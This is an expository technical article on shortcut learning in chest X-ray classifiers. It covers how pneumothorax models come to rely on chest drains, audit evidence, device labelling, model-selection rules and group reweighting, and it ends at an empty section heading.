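# Training Methods That Reduce Chest Radiograph Models' Reliance on Support Devices

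## Why chest radiograph models learn to rely on support devices

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that scores a chest X-ray from 0 to 1 for each disease on its list. Most current classifiers are neural networks with an encoder, which turns the image into a vector of numbers (its features), and a final layer, which turns those features into disease scores. Developers train them on large public collections. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients, and CheXpert, from Stanford, holds 224,314 images of 65,240 patients. Software extracted the disease labels in both collections from radiologists' written reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some of the positive labels in ChestX-ray14 belong to images taken after treatment.

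Support devices are the tubes, drains, lines, wires and implants visible on a radiograph. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026), which covers children in intensive care, lists devices ranging from breathing and feeding tubes to central venous catheters, pacing wires and chest drains. The chest drain matters most here because of its link to pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall and can be life-threatening. Doctors usually find a pneumothorax on a chest radiograph. They then watch it, insert a tube or operate, according to *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel and colleagues, 2021). A drain on a radiograph therefore normally means that someone has already made the diagnosis.

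A chest drain is a shortcut for a classifier learning to detect pneumothorax, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. It is an imperfect predictor because some patients have a drain for another reason or keep it after the pneumothorax has resolved, and some with a pneumothorax have no drain yet.

### A worked example with 400 images

Suppose a training set has 400 images, half of them with pneumothorax. "Healthy" below means only "without pneumothorax".

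| | Drain visible | No drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 150 (aligned) | 50 (misaligned) |
| Healthy | 50 (misaligned) | 150 (aligned) |

The device shortcut gives the correct label in the two aligned groups and the wrong label in the two misaligned groups. Untreated patients, whom a detector would help most, are in the top right cell.

A classifier can score fairly well overall without having learned anything about lungs. A rule that ignores the lungs and reports disease whenever there is a drain is right on all 300 aligned images and wrong on all 100 misaligned ones, so its accuracy is 75%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, is zero. The other common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one (ties count half, and 0.5 is chance). The drain rule has an AUROC of 0.75 on the whole set,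 1.0 on the aligned cases alone and 0 on the misaligned cases alone.

Real networks do learn something about lungs, but standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), also encourages them to use support devices such as chest drains. ERM minimizes the average loss over all training images, where the loss is a penalty that grows as the score departs from the label. With the usual loss, the best possible score for an image equals the share of diseased patients among all training images with the same visible features, and a drain is one of those features. If 150 of the 200 training images with a drain show disease (75%), compared with 50 of the 200 without one (25%), using the drain to predict disease can lower the loss.

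Now take a patient with no drain and a faint line near the edge of the lung, and suppose that such a line is twice as common with pneumothorax as without. In other words, it has a likelihood ratio of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease before the evidence by the likelihood ratio:

- No drain, training proportions: 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, a probability of 40%.
- Equal prevalence (half of the patients diseased): 1 × 2 = 2, a probability of 67%.
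- Drain, training proportions: 3 × 2 = 6, a probability of 86%.

With a threshold of 50%, the classifier misses the untreated patient and flags the treated one on the same lung evidence. To cross the threshold, an undrained patient needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 3. A drained patient crosses it unless the lungs speak against disease by 3 to 1 or more. (The sum assumes that a lung sign carries the same weight with and without a drain. That is a simplification, since a working drain removes some of the air.)

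For this training set, 40% is the right answer. But the 25% reflects how many patients doctors had already treated when the images were taken, which has little to do with the chance of pneumothorax in a breathless person who has just arrived at an emergency unit. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes standard training similarly, as fitting each device group to that group's own disease rate.

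A hospital could correct that offset by lowering the threshold for undrained patients, but this would not fix a second problem. A network that finds an easy feature may learn less about the hard one. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) showed this with composite images whose top and bottom halves each predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers blanked out the top half. Accuracy on the bottom half alone stayed above 98% when the top half had been harder to learn. When the top half had been easier, accuracy fell to about 50% (chance) in two of three pairings and to 69% in the third.

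The composites are an extreme case, because predicting disease from real drains alone is wrong often enough that the network still gains by learning about lungs. But drains do seem to be easier to learn than lung features. Murali and colleagues also measured prediction depth, the number of layers after which a network's provisional answer for an image stops changing. They used a 121-layer network and two versions of the NIH data, which had the same healthy patients but different diseased ones. The mean depth was 53 when every diseased patient had a drain and 75 when none did.

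### Evidence from audits

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to drains. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a published ChestX-ray14 network by eye and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked drains on the pneumothorax images in the test set. The overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the easier cases dominated the overall figure. The network did worse on the more dangerous cases, because untreated pneumothoraces can kill and treated ones are usually benign.

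Murali and colleagues later obtained 0.94 and 0.74 on NIH data, using the same healthy images in both comparisons. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues found 0.85 and 0.77 on CheXpert. By comparison, the pure drain rule from the worked example would get 0.88 and 0.38 on a split of this kind.

Untreated pneumothoraces may be smaller and harder to see, but a test at a Munich hospital indicates that size is not the full explanation for a gap like this. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) ran CheXNet, a well-known classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, on 1,476 radiographs with pneumothorax and 4,782 without, all taken with patients lying on their backs. Chest tubes were present in 73% of the first set and 13% of the second, so 63% of the patients with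 a tube had a pneumothorax, against 9% of those without. The team sorted the pneumothoraces by size and computed AUROC separately for aligned and misaligned cases. It was between 0.80 and 0.88 on aligned cases but between 0.48 and 0.59 on misaligned cases, where even the largest pneumothoraces, more than 2 cm wide, reached only 0.55.

The same team tested CheXNet on 563 upright radiographs from the emergency unit, which were free of tubes and other foreign material. This is close to the setting in which a detector would be useful. CheXNet reached an AUROC of 0.72 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.96 for the pooled reading of three radiology residents and 0.84 for that of residents from other specialties. The change of hospital may explain some of the shortfall, but a classifier that relied on tubes in training would also be expected to perform poorly on images without them.

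An algorithm can also help reveal shortcuts by finding the patients on whom a model does badly. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) built one in *Slicing Through Bias*. Their method is called slice discovery, where a slice is a set of similar images. It takes the features just before the model's final layer, compresses them to 128 numbers, and clusters diseased and healthy images separately. It then ranks the clusters by the average squared difference between the model's score and the label, and a person inspects the best and worst clusters to see what their images share.

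For pneumothorax, the clusters again suggested reliance on drains. Scores were higher with a drain than without one in both diseased and healthy images, in both sexes, and in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The result for healthy images is more informative because the size of a pneumothorax cannot explain a higher score in someone who doesn't have one.

Drains also accounted for much of the difference in how pneumothorax classifiers perform on men and women, which earlier work had found even after training on equal numbers of each. In the drain-annotated sample from CheXpert, 23% of healthy men had a drain, compared with 15% of healthy women. Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUROC between the sexes on a test set with the natural share of drains, but the difference was no longer significant when they equalized drains across the sexes.

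The second disease they examined was atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air and collapses. Here the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in ECG wires, the leads that monitor a patient's heartbeat. The researchers, who are not radiologists, checked 100 random images from each cluster:

| Cluster | Atelectasis: share with ECG wires | No atelectasis: share with ECG wires |
| --- | --- | --- |
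| Best scores | 99% | 10% |
| Worst scores | 50% | 95% |

The model did well on diseased patients with heart-monitor wires and on healthy patients without them, as expected if it used the wires as a shortcut. This evidence is weaker than that for drains because people on a heart monitor differ from other patients in many ways, and nobody in this study removed or balanced the wires to see whether the scores changed. It still suggests that the problem extends beyond one device and one disease.

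Estimates of how common drains are differ even for ChestX-ray14. The 2019 audit reported 80%, while Olesen and colleagues counted drains in 50% of men and 43% of women with pneumothorax. They advised caution because they had used a different set of annotations. The 75% in the worked example is near the upper end of the published figures.

### Newer models

The networks in those audits were mostly trained from scratch or pretrained on photographs of everyday objects. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, an encoder already trained on a very large dataset. One family follows CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a radiograph and a matching description get similar vectors. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on pneumothorax without further training.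 Five did better when the patients with pneumothorax had drains, on a precision-based measure adjusted for how rare the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset, so its performance had little room to drop when patients had no drains.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, August 2026) examined MedCLIP, one of the five, more closely. The study froze MedCLIP's image encoder and trained 17 linear probes, small classifiers that use features from successive depths of the encoder, to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. This gap looks far smaller than the one from 2019.

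The two gaps measure different things. The MedCLIP study split both the diseased and the healthy images by whether a drain was present, so each AUROC compares patients who all have a drain or all lack one. Within either group, the drain cannot help or hurt the ranking. A model that relied only on the drain would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap, so a small gap in this study is compatible with heavy reliance on drains.

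The stronger hint in this study comes from the probes' confidence, defined as the distance of the score from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the encoder's 16 blocks, and then the groups separated. In earlier experiments with artificial marks on images, localized shortcuts had also appeared in the late layers. Among healthy patients, confidence ended higher for those with a drain than for those without, but distance from 0.5 does not show whether the score moved toward disease or away from it. The drain labels were also unreliable. A detector had supplied them for the healthy images, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected showed a drain despite being labeled as having none. The study is consistent with a drain shortcut in MedCLIP but does not establish how strong it is.

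Comparing aligned with misaligned cases tests more directly whether newer encoders still have the problem. Kina and Petersen did this in September 2026 with two frozen medical foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. They trained only a small classifier on top of each, using CheXpert images in the same proportions as the worked example, where 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones had a drain. With MedSigLIP, AUROC was about 0.89 on aligned cases and 0.57 on misaligned ones. With MedImageInsight, it was about 0.90 and 0.64. The test set had only 100 images, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A better encoder represents the drain along with the rest of the image, and the classifier still lowers its average loss by using it.

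Newly built models show the same pattern. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent develop a pneumothorax classifier on ChestX-ray14. Before any correction for drains, 84% of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Images with drains made up 40% of its false alarms, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role.

At least one classifier, however, has detected pneumothorax well in patients without a drain. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial classifier on subgroups that included patients with and without a drain. Its AUROC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.98, and no subgroup's result was inferior to that for the whole test set. Ordinary radiographs therefore contain the lung evidence needed to detect a pneumothorax.

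### The aim of training

The methods in the following sections aim to stop the classifier's score from depending on the device while preserving its ability to detect the disease. If two patients have the same lungs and only one has a drain, they should get the same score. Both parts of the goal matter, because a classifier that gives every patient a score of 0.5 doesn't depend on the device but can't detect the disease either.

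Models should not always ignore the device. When a doctor follows up a patient who already has a chest drain, the drain is real information about the patient's history, and a tool for follow-up could reasonably use it. The user guidance that the coding agent wrote for the model of Zhao and colleagues recommends the model for screening, including after procedures that can cause a pneumothorax, "before any chest drain is inserted", and lists patients who already have a drain as a group for whom nobody has validated it. The concern here is detection in patients who have not yet been treated, and a score that rises only once a drain is in place comes too late for them.

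## Preparing device labels, data splits and a selection rule

Most methods for making a classifier less dependent on drains need a record of which images show one. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert lack this record, so developers have to create it. They also have to divide the patients into a training set, a validation set for choosing among models and a test set for the final measurement. Before comparing models, they need to decide what counts as the better one.

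### Which device label to use

CheXpert has a "Support Devices" label that marks the presence of any medical device. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used it as the shortcut label for pneumothorax. Using this label requires no extra annotation, but a patient with only a pacemaker gets the same value as a patient with a chest drain. Suppose a developer uses it to balance the training set, so that devices are equally common among diseased and healthy patients. If 70% of the diseased patients with a device have a drain, compared with 10% of the healthy patients with a device, drains are still seven times as common among the diseased, and the network can still use them to predict pneumothorax.

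Drain-specific labels are therefore the better choice for pneumothorax, and people without medical training can produce usable ones. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students label frontal CheXpert images independently, discuss their disagreements and discard any image they couldn't agree on. They stopped once they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain.

The team then built test sets of 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. In one version every patient with pneumothorax had a drain, and in another none did. They trained networks on CheXpert alone and tested them on both collections, using a radiologist's drain labels for ChestX-ray14. The mean AUROCs were:

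| Training images | CheXpert, drain | CheXpert, no drain | ChestX-ray14, drain | ChestX-ray14, no drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

Six times as much training data raised all four figures but narrowed the gap only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on ChestX-ray14. Results on ChestX-ray14 varied by up to 0.04 between training samples, so the small change there means little. Unlike in the worked example, none of the healthy images in these tests had a drain, so a model that relied only on drains would score 1.0 when the diseased patients had drains and 0.5 when they did not. A test of a mitigation method also needs healthy patients with a drain.

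The main public source of drain labels for ChestX-ray14 is NEATX, which Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues introduced in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023). Two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, studied annotation guidelines, then rated each image from 0 (certainly no drain) to 1 (certainly a drain) in steps of 0.25. They kept the 3,543 of 3,709 images on which both were certain. A detector trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.92 on other non-expert labels and 0.90 on a radiologist's held-out labels, so the labels seem good enough for training. The choice of network mattered more, since a standard ResNet trained on the same labels reached only about 0.6. Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm beats another, which is a good reason to save expert time for the test set.

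### Extending a few labels to many images

People rarely label 100,000 images by hand. They usually label a subset, train a detector on it, and use the detector's predictions as device pseudo-labels for the rest.

NEATX contains only images labeled as pneumothorax, so it has no healthy patients with drains. To find some, Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on NEATX and ran it on the ChestX-ray14 images without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues later used these pseudo-labels, which put a drain in 10,494 of 22,931 healthy test images, or 46%. Zhao and colleagues, who also trained their detector on NEATX, found drains in about 16% of healthy images in the same collection. At least one of the detectors is probably far off. One likely cause is that drains are much more common in patients with pneumothorax, so a detector trained only on those patients can assign drains too often to others.

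Murali and colleagues took their labels from radiology reports instead. They worked with radiologists to list terms such as "pigtail catheters" and "thoracostomy tubes", and searched for them in the reports of MIMIC-CXR, another large collection. They then trained a detector on the labelled images and ran it on ChestX-ray14. This approach covers patients with and without pneumothorax, but it misses any drain not mentioned in the report. The detector also has to work on images from a different hospital.

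The method of Nadir and colleagues labels devices without training a detector. An expert picks a few examples with and without a device, divided evenly between diseased and healthy patients. A pretrained encoder turns them into feature vectors, and the method averages the vectors for each device label. Every other image gets the label whose average vector is closest in direction to its own. The examples are divided evenly because, if most of those with a device showed disease, an image could get the device label partly for looking diseased.

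#### What pseudo-label errors do

Even a good detector mislabels many images in the groups that matter most. In the worked example of 400 images, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find 90% of the drains and correctly label 90% of the images without one.

| Group according to the detector | Correct | Misfiled | Total | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased with drain | 135 | 5 | 140 | 4% |
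| Diseased without drain | 45 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Healthy with drain | 45 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Healthy without drain | 135 | 5 | 140 | 4% |

Each rare group loses 5 of its 50 images and gains 15 mislabeled ones from a group three times its size, because the same error rate applies to both. The problem gets worse as the shortcut gets stronger. If 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy patients had a drain, 68% of the images in each rare group would be mislabeled.

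These errors weaken any method that gives the rare groups extra weight. If the developer gives the four groups in the table equal total weight, the weighted share of images that show a drain falls from 75% to 61% among diseased images and rises from 25% to 39% among healthy ones. Correct labels would have brought both shares to 50%. Balancing with these pseudo-labels therefore removes a little more than half of the association between drains and disease.

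The detector's threshold affects which rare group has more mislabeled images. Missed drains contaminate the diseased group without drains, while false detections contaminate the healthy group with drains. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 98% but cut specificity to 80%, 3 of the 43 images in the diseased group without drains would be mislabeled (7%), compared with 30 of the 79 in the healthy group with drains (38%). The detector of Zhao and colleagues had a similar imbalance. It found every drain in its held-out test, so all its errors were false detections.

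A developer can set separate thresholds for diseased and healthy images, because the training images already have disease labels. Using a low threshold for diseased images and a high one for healthy images limits labeling errors in both rare groups. If the high threshold has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 7% of the images in each rare group are mislabeled, and each group keeps 40 of its 50 real members.

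Another option is to discard uncertain images. Kina and Petersen, whose detector had an AUROC of only 0.84, kept only the images with roughly the highest and lowest tenths of scores. The remaining labels should be more accurate, but faint or partly hidden drains are likely to be missing from both training and testing.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps every image. It trains a detector on a small labeled set and on the detector's own confident predictions for unlabeled images. With a single confidence threshold, images from common groups would pass sooner and skew the pseudo-labels toward those groups. The method therefore fixes the threshold for the smallest group and sets the others so that each group contributes about the same number of images. It uses the resulting pseudo-labels for training and keeps the true labels for validation.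 On photographs and text, the method needed labels for at most 1.5% of the examples to come close to the worst-group accuracy achieved with full annotation. The same saving in labels may not hold for drains, which can be thin and easy to miss.

Wrong disease labels do similar damage. If report-reading software mistakenly assigns pneumothorax to 5% of the 150 healthy patients without drains, seven or eight false cases join the 50 real ones in the untreated group. A method that concentrates on the worst-performing group then pushes the network to fit those errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports this weakness in group DRO, a widely used method of this type, on photographs with deliberately corrupted class labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) suggests using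 a small, carefully labeled set to decide how much weight each training image gets. In its experiments, nearly all minority-group images with wrong labels received weights close to zero, and worst-group performance barely fell.

### Dividing the patients

ChestX-ray14 averages 3.6 images per patient. If one patient's images are split between training and evaluation sets, the network can do well by recognizing that patient's anatomy or the position of a particular drain. Each patient should therefore appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets, both for this network and for the drain detector. Before labeling NEATX, Cheplygina and colleagues removed every patient who appeared in the radiologist's labeled images, so that those images could serve as an independent test.

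Kina and Petersen kept only one image per patient. When a patient had several, they prioritized images with pneumothorax and misaligned images. This choice also enlarged the rare groups.

The validation and test sets both need enough images in each of the four groups. With 25 diseased and 25 healthy misaligned images, as in Kina and Petersen's test sets, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15. With 100 of each, the margin is about 0.07. Repeating the training ten times, as they did, measures how much the networks vary but doesn't shrink this margin, because every run uses the same test patients.

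Finding those images can take a lot of labeling. If a quarter of pneumothorax patients have no drain, an annotator must check about 400 of their images to find 100 without a drain. If 5% of healthy patients have a drain, finding 100 images with one takes about 2,000. A detector can shorten the search by flagging candidates for a person to confirm. Some images should still come from a random sample, or the test set will contain only drains that the detector can find.

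Varying how often the shortcut and label occur together in the test set also helps. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) used the original test set, a balanced one with no association between shortcut and label, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images had shortcut-label combinations that were rare in training. A classifier that has stopped using the shortcut should perform about equally well on all three.

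### Choosing among trained models

Training produces many candidate models because developers try different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty) and save checkpoints (copies of the network at different stages of training). They usually keep the candidate with the best average result on the validation set. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, kept the checkpoint with the highest overall AUROC.

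That rule can restore the shortcut when drains and disease have the same association in the validation set as in the training set. AUROC compares every diseased image with every healthy one, so a validation set like the worked example has 40,000 pairs. Only the diseased patient has a drain in 22,500 pairs (aligned), only the healthy patient has one in 2,500 (misaligned), and both or neither have one in the other 15,000. Overall AUROC gives aligned pairs nine times the total weight of misaligned pairs. A checkpoint that gains 0.02 in AUROC on aligned pairs can lose almost 0.18 on misaligned pairs and still be selected, if AUROC on the remaining pairs doesn't change.

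Won et al. (2025), in *SpurBreast*, describe the same problem in breast MRI, where a model can do well in training and validation by relying on a feature that fails in the test set. *Just Train Twice* (2021) measured how much the selection rule matters on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the shortcut. Its method trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when the researchers tuned the method on worst-group validation accuracy, but only 62.5% when they tuned it on average accuracy. Standard training, tuned on the worst group, reached 72.6%, so tuning on average accuracy more than canceled the method's benefit. It typically led to longer training and weaker regularization (a penalty on large network weights), whereas reweighting methods need limited training and sufficiently strong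 regularization.

Kina and Petersen select by the harmonic mean of the aligned AUROC, *A*, and the misaligned AUROC, *M*, which is 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*M*). Three invented candidates show how it differs from the ordinary mean and from a worst-case rule, which looks only at the lower value:

| Candidate | Aligned | Misaligned | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean | Lower value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
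| A | 0.98 | 0.60 | **0.790** | 0.744 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.780 | **0.772** | 0.70 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.725 | 0.725 | **0.72** |

The ordinary mean selects candidate A, which does best on aligned cases, where the drain predicts the label. The worst-case rule selects C, which loses 0.13 on aligned cases and gains 0.02 on misaligned ones. That gain is well within the margin of error even with 100 images per group. The harmonic mean selects B. Under this rule, a small gain on misaligned cases counts (*A*/*M*)² times as much as an equal gain on aligned cases, where *A* and *M* are the aligned and misaligned scores. This weight is 2.7 for candidate A and barely above 1 for candidate C, because it falls toward 1 as the gap between the two scores closes.

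Worst-group accuracy is noisier than either AUROC because it is measured on a single group at a fixed threshold. Nadir and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy and used cross-validation to reduce the noise. They divided the patients into several parts, held out each part in turn and recorded the training length that gave the best worst-group accuracy on that part. They then retrained on all the parts for the median length.

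The harmonic mean would be the same for B if its two AUROCs were swapped, even though a drain would then lower the disease score, so developers should report both values. A selection rule also can't help much when all the candidates rely on the drain. When Kina and Petersen used standard training on the frozen MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight encoders, selecting by the harmonic mean instead of validation loss changed the misaligned AUROCs by less than 0.01. The rule should matter more for methods with an adjustable penalty, because their candidates can differ widely in how much they rely on the drain.

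Developers should fix the selection rule before training and leave the test set unused until they have chosen a model. Zhao and colleagues let their coding agent try 30 rounds of changes, judged by one validation measure chosen at the start, and ran the test only afterwards. The best of 30 noisy validation scores is partly due to luck, so it shouldn't also be used as an estimate of performance.

### When validation images have no device labels

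If the validation images lack device labels, it is usually best to label some of them. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with a validation set of only 119 images, though this fell to 76.0% with half as many.

Pseudo-labels are the next option, but their errors make a classifier look less dependent on drains than it is. With the 90% detector from the example above, the pure drain rule would appear to have an aligned AUROC of 0.96 and a misaligned AUROC of 0.25, when the true values are 1.0 and 0. Pseudo-labels may still rank the candidates correctly if the detector's errors don't favor one of them.

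Some methods infer groups without any device labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses loss to infer them, because images that contradict a shortcut tend to have a high loss. It splits the validation set into inferred groups and keeps the candidate with the best accuracy in its worst group. The share of minority images differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the inferred groups, so the separation was far from complete. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) also selects by inferred groups. In its comparison on photographs of faces, many rival methods did worse than standard training when they had to select by average accuracy. On radiographs, a high-loss group might consist of images with small pneumothoraces or wrong disease labels, so someone should look at a sample before trusting the group.

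A simpler rule is to select the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is the lower of sensitivity and specificity. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with others that need no group labels. On CheXpert, selecting by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 30.9 points below the best possible choice, compared with 10.4 points for overall AUROC and only 0.4 for worst-class accuracy. But the groups in that test were unrelated to devices, and the researchers classed the dataset as having unequal class and group sizes, not a shortcut. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs whose only listed problem was a shortcut, worst-class accuracy was only slightly better than overall accuracy as a selection rule (1.5 points below the best possible choice against 1.9).

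The worked example shows why selecting by worst-class accuracy can fail for drains. The pure drain rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 75%, so its worst-class accuracy is 75% even though it is wrong on every misaligned image. It would be selected over a classifier that used only the lungs and was right 70% of the time in all four groups, because that classifier's worst-class accuracy is 70%.

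## Balancing disease and device groups in the training data

A developer who has device labels can remove the correlation between drains and disease in the data by changing how much each of the four groups (diseased or not, with or without a drain) contributes to training. The network and the type of loss stay the same.

### Resampling and weighting

Developers usually even out the groups in one of these ways, shown here for the worked example:

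| Method | Each aligned group | Each misaligned group | Images per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsampling | a random 50 of the 150 | all 50 | 200 |
| Oversampling | all 150 | all 50, three times each | 600 |
| Weighting | all 150, weight 0.67 | all 50, weight 2 | 400 |

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. It makes training faster but discards half of this training set. If 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy patients had a drain, the two smallest groups would have 10 images each, and subsampling would keep only 40 of the 400 images.

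Oversampling repeats the images in the rare groups. The program often does this by picking one of the four groups at random, then an image from that group. It can shift or rotate each copy slightly, but the copies still show the same patient.

Weighting multiplies the loss on each image by *n*/(4*n_g*), where *n* is the number of training images and *n_g* is the number in that image's group. The weight is 400/(4 × 150) ≈ 0.67 for an aligned image and 400/(4 × 50) = 2 for a misaligned one, so each group has a total weight of 100. Diseased images then have half the total weight, as do images with a drain. Diseased images with a drain have a quarter, which equals ½ × ½, so disease and device are independent in the weighted data.

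The best possible score for the patient with the faint line near the edge of the lung is now 67% with or without a drain. Previously, it was 40% without a drain and 86% with one.

This formula also sets the share of diseased patients to 50%. That suits the worked example but would inflate the scores if only 5% of the training images showed pneumothorax. To keep the original shares, a developer can use the weight *n_y* × *n_d*/(*n* × *n_g*), where *n_y* is the number of images with the same disease label and *n_d* is the number with the same device label. This weighting also makes disease and device independent, and it gives the same weights in the worked example.

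### Balancing disease alone or devices alone

Developers often balance disease by default because most diseases are rare, but this does not remove the association between disease and the drain. The worked example already has 200 diseased and 200 healthy images, so balancing disease gives every image a weight of 1. It also has 200 images with a drain and 200 without, so balancing devices leaves the weights at 1 too. Disease is still present in 75% of the images with a drain and 25% of those without.

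In any training set, weighting by disease alone or device alone leaves the odds ratio between drain and disease unchanged. In this example, the odds ratio is (150 × 150)/(50 × 50) = 9. A disease weight multiplies both diseased groups by the same number, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A device weight cancels in the same way, so applying one weight after the other also leaves the odds ratio at 9. Only weights computed jointly for the four combinations of disease and drain bring it down to 1.

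### Why a network can still memorize the exceptions

Weighting changes how much the 100 rare images count but doesn't add new ones. A large network may be able to fit all 400 training images perfectly, and a loss of zero stays zero at any weight. The network could reach zero loss by using the drain to classify the 300 aligned images and memorizing the 100 exceptions from incidental details, such as the shape of a particular patient's ribs. It hasn't memorized a new patient with an untreated pneumothorax, so it relies on the drain, which is absent, and misses the disease.

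Subsampling removes the benefit of that strategy. The drain predicts the correct label for only 100 of the remaining 200 images, so relying on it doesn't reduce the number of images the model must memorize.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found this difference on photographs and synthetic data. Making the network larger increased worst-group error under weighting but reduced it under subsampling. On photographs of celebrity faces, a large network with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network with weighting. Their average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

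A developer who prefers weighting because it keeps all the data should therefore train for a limited time with strong regularization, as *Just Train Twice* also found. Extreme weights also amplify labeling errors. If 95% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy patients have drains, images of diseased patients without drains and healthy patients with them would each have a weight of 10, while the rest would have a weight of 0.53. One wrong label in a rare group would then count as much as 19 ordinary images.

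### Tests on radiographs

Researchers have seldom tested balanced sampling on its own on radiographs with real drains. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reported in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that it rivals more elaborate methods on photographs and other standard benchmarks. But Kina and Petersen didn't include it in their comparison of methods on drains, and Zhao and colleagues combined it with other methods.

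Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of balancing most directly in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a linear final layer to detect pneumothorax in CheXpert, using features from RAD-DINO, a frozen chest radiograph encoder. One training set had 576 patients with both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after training on this set and 56.0% after training on balanced groups.

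That is an improvement, but 56% is not much better than chance for that group. With 25 test patients per group, the margin of error on each figure is also almost 20 percentage points. The comparison favors balancing because the first training set had no misaligned images to discourage reliance on the drain. It is weaker evidence about a set like the worked example, which has some. Weighting couldn't have repaired the first set because two of its groups were empty, so the developers needed new images.

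Tests with other shortcuts are less encouraging. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) studied pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The shortcut they tested was the direction of the X-ray beam, which is usually back to front (PA) for patients who can stand and front to back (AP) for patients in bed. In the most biased of the training sets they drew from ChestX-ray14, about 95% of the images with effusion were PA and 97% of those without were AP.

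To measure dependence on the view, the researchers changed it with an image generator and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. In the most biased setting, repeating images from the rare groups lowered this rate from 59% to 47%, a drop within the range of variation between training runs. With 75% of effusions in PA images, the rate rose from 25% to 31%. Part of that rise may come from the measure, which counts scores that cross 50%, because repeating rare positive images can push more scores close to that threshold. AUROC on the edited images improved by 0.04 to 0.05 in both settings. Repeating images from the rare groups therefore probably helped a little, but the classifier still depended heavily on the view.

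*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) also suggests that weighting alone is not enough. The researchers made patient sex a shortcut for detecting pneumonia in CheXpert. Weighting combined with a further penalty did better than weighting with ordinary regularization when the link between sex and pneumonia changed in the test set, but the two performed about equally when the link stayed the same.

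### What balancing leaves in place

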